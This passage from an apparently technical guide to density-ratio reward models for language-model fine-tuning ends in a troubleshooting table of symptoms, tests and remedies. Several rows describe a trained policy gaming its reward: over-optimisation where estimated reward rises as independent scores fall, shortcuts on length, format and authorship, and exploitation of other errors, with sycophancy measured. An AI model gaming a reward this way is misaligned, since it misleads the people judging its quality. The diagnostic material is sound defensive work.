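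The most reliable test is to label responses from the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing a short reinforcement learning run or best-of-N selection with at least two reference policies from different model families, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness before and after. A larger beta or an earlier stop limits the damage without extra work but gives up some improvement. In the example, approval reaches only 0.60 when 0.80 was possible. Refitting the ratio on freshly labelled policy responses corrects the errors that matter most, but it requires new labels in every round.

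### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio doesn't average one over denominator samples | Missing class-size correction, wrong denominator or overfitting | Average for each prompt; compare weighted features with the numerator's | Fix the constant, or refit with a less flexible model |
| Good ranking but poor calibration | Log-ratios on the wrong scale | Group held-out responses by estimated ratio | Rescale the log-ratios; needs held-out labels |
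| Near-perfect accuracy with an average ratio near zero | The distributions barely overlap | Look for typical log-ratios of 20 or more | Use one author for both sets or a bounded ratio; telescoping needs several classifiers |
| Reward follows length or format within prompts | Surface shortcut | Surface-only classifier; edit style and keep content | Match the pairs or remove the feature; may discard real quality |
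| Reward follows the model that wrote the response | Authorship shortcut | Compare responses by a single author | Collect new data from one author |
| Seeds disagree about particular responses | Too few data near them | Compare log-ratios across runs | Label more responses of that kind |
| Chosen and rejected responses both become less likely | Linked gradients | Track the two log-probabilities separately | Rebalance the gradients; slower separation and a changed optimum |
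| Estimated reward rises while independent scores fall | Over-optimisation | Label the policy's own responses at several KL divergences | Raise beta, cap the ratio or refit on fresh labels; less improvement or more labelling |
| One bias disappears and another quality gets worse | The policy exploits a different error | Measure several traits and correctness on the policy's responses | Correct the errors together and retest after training |
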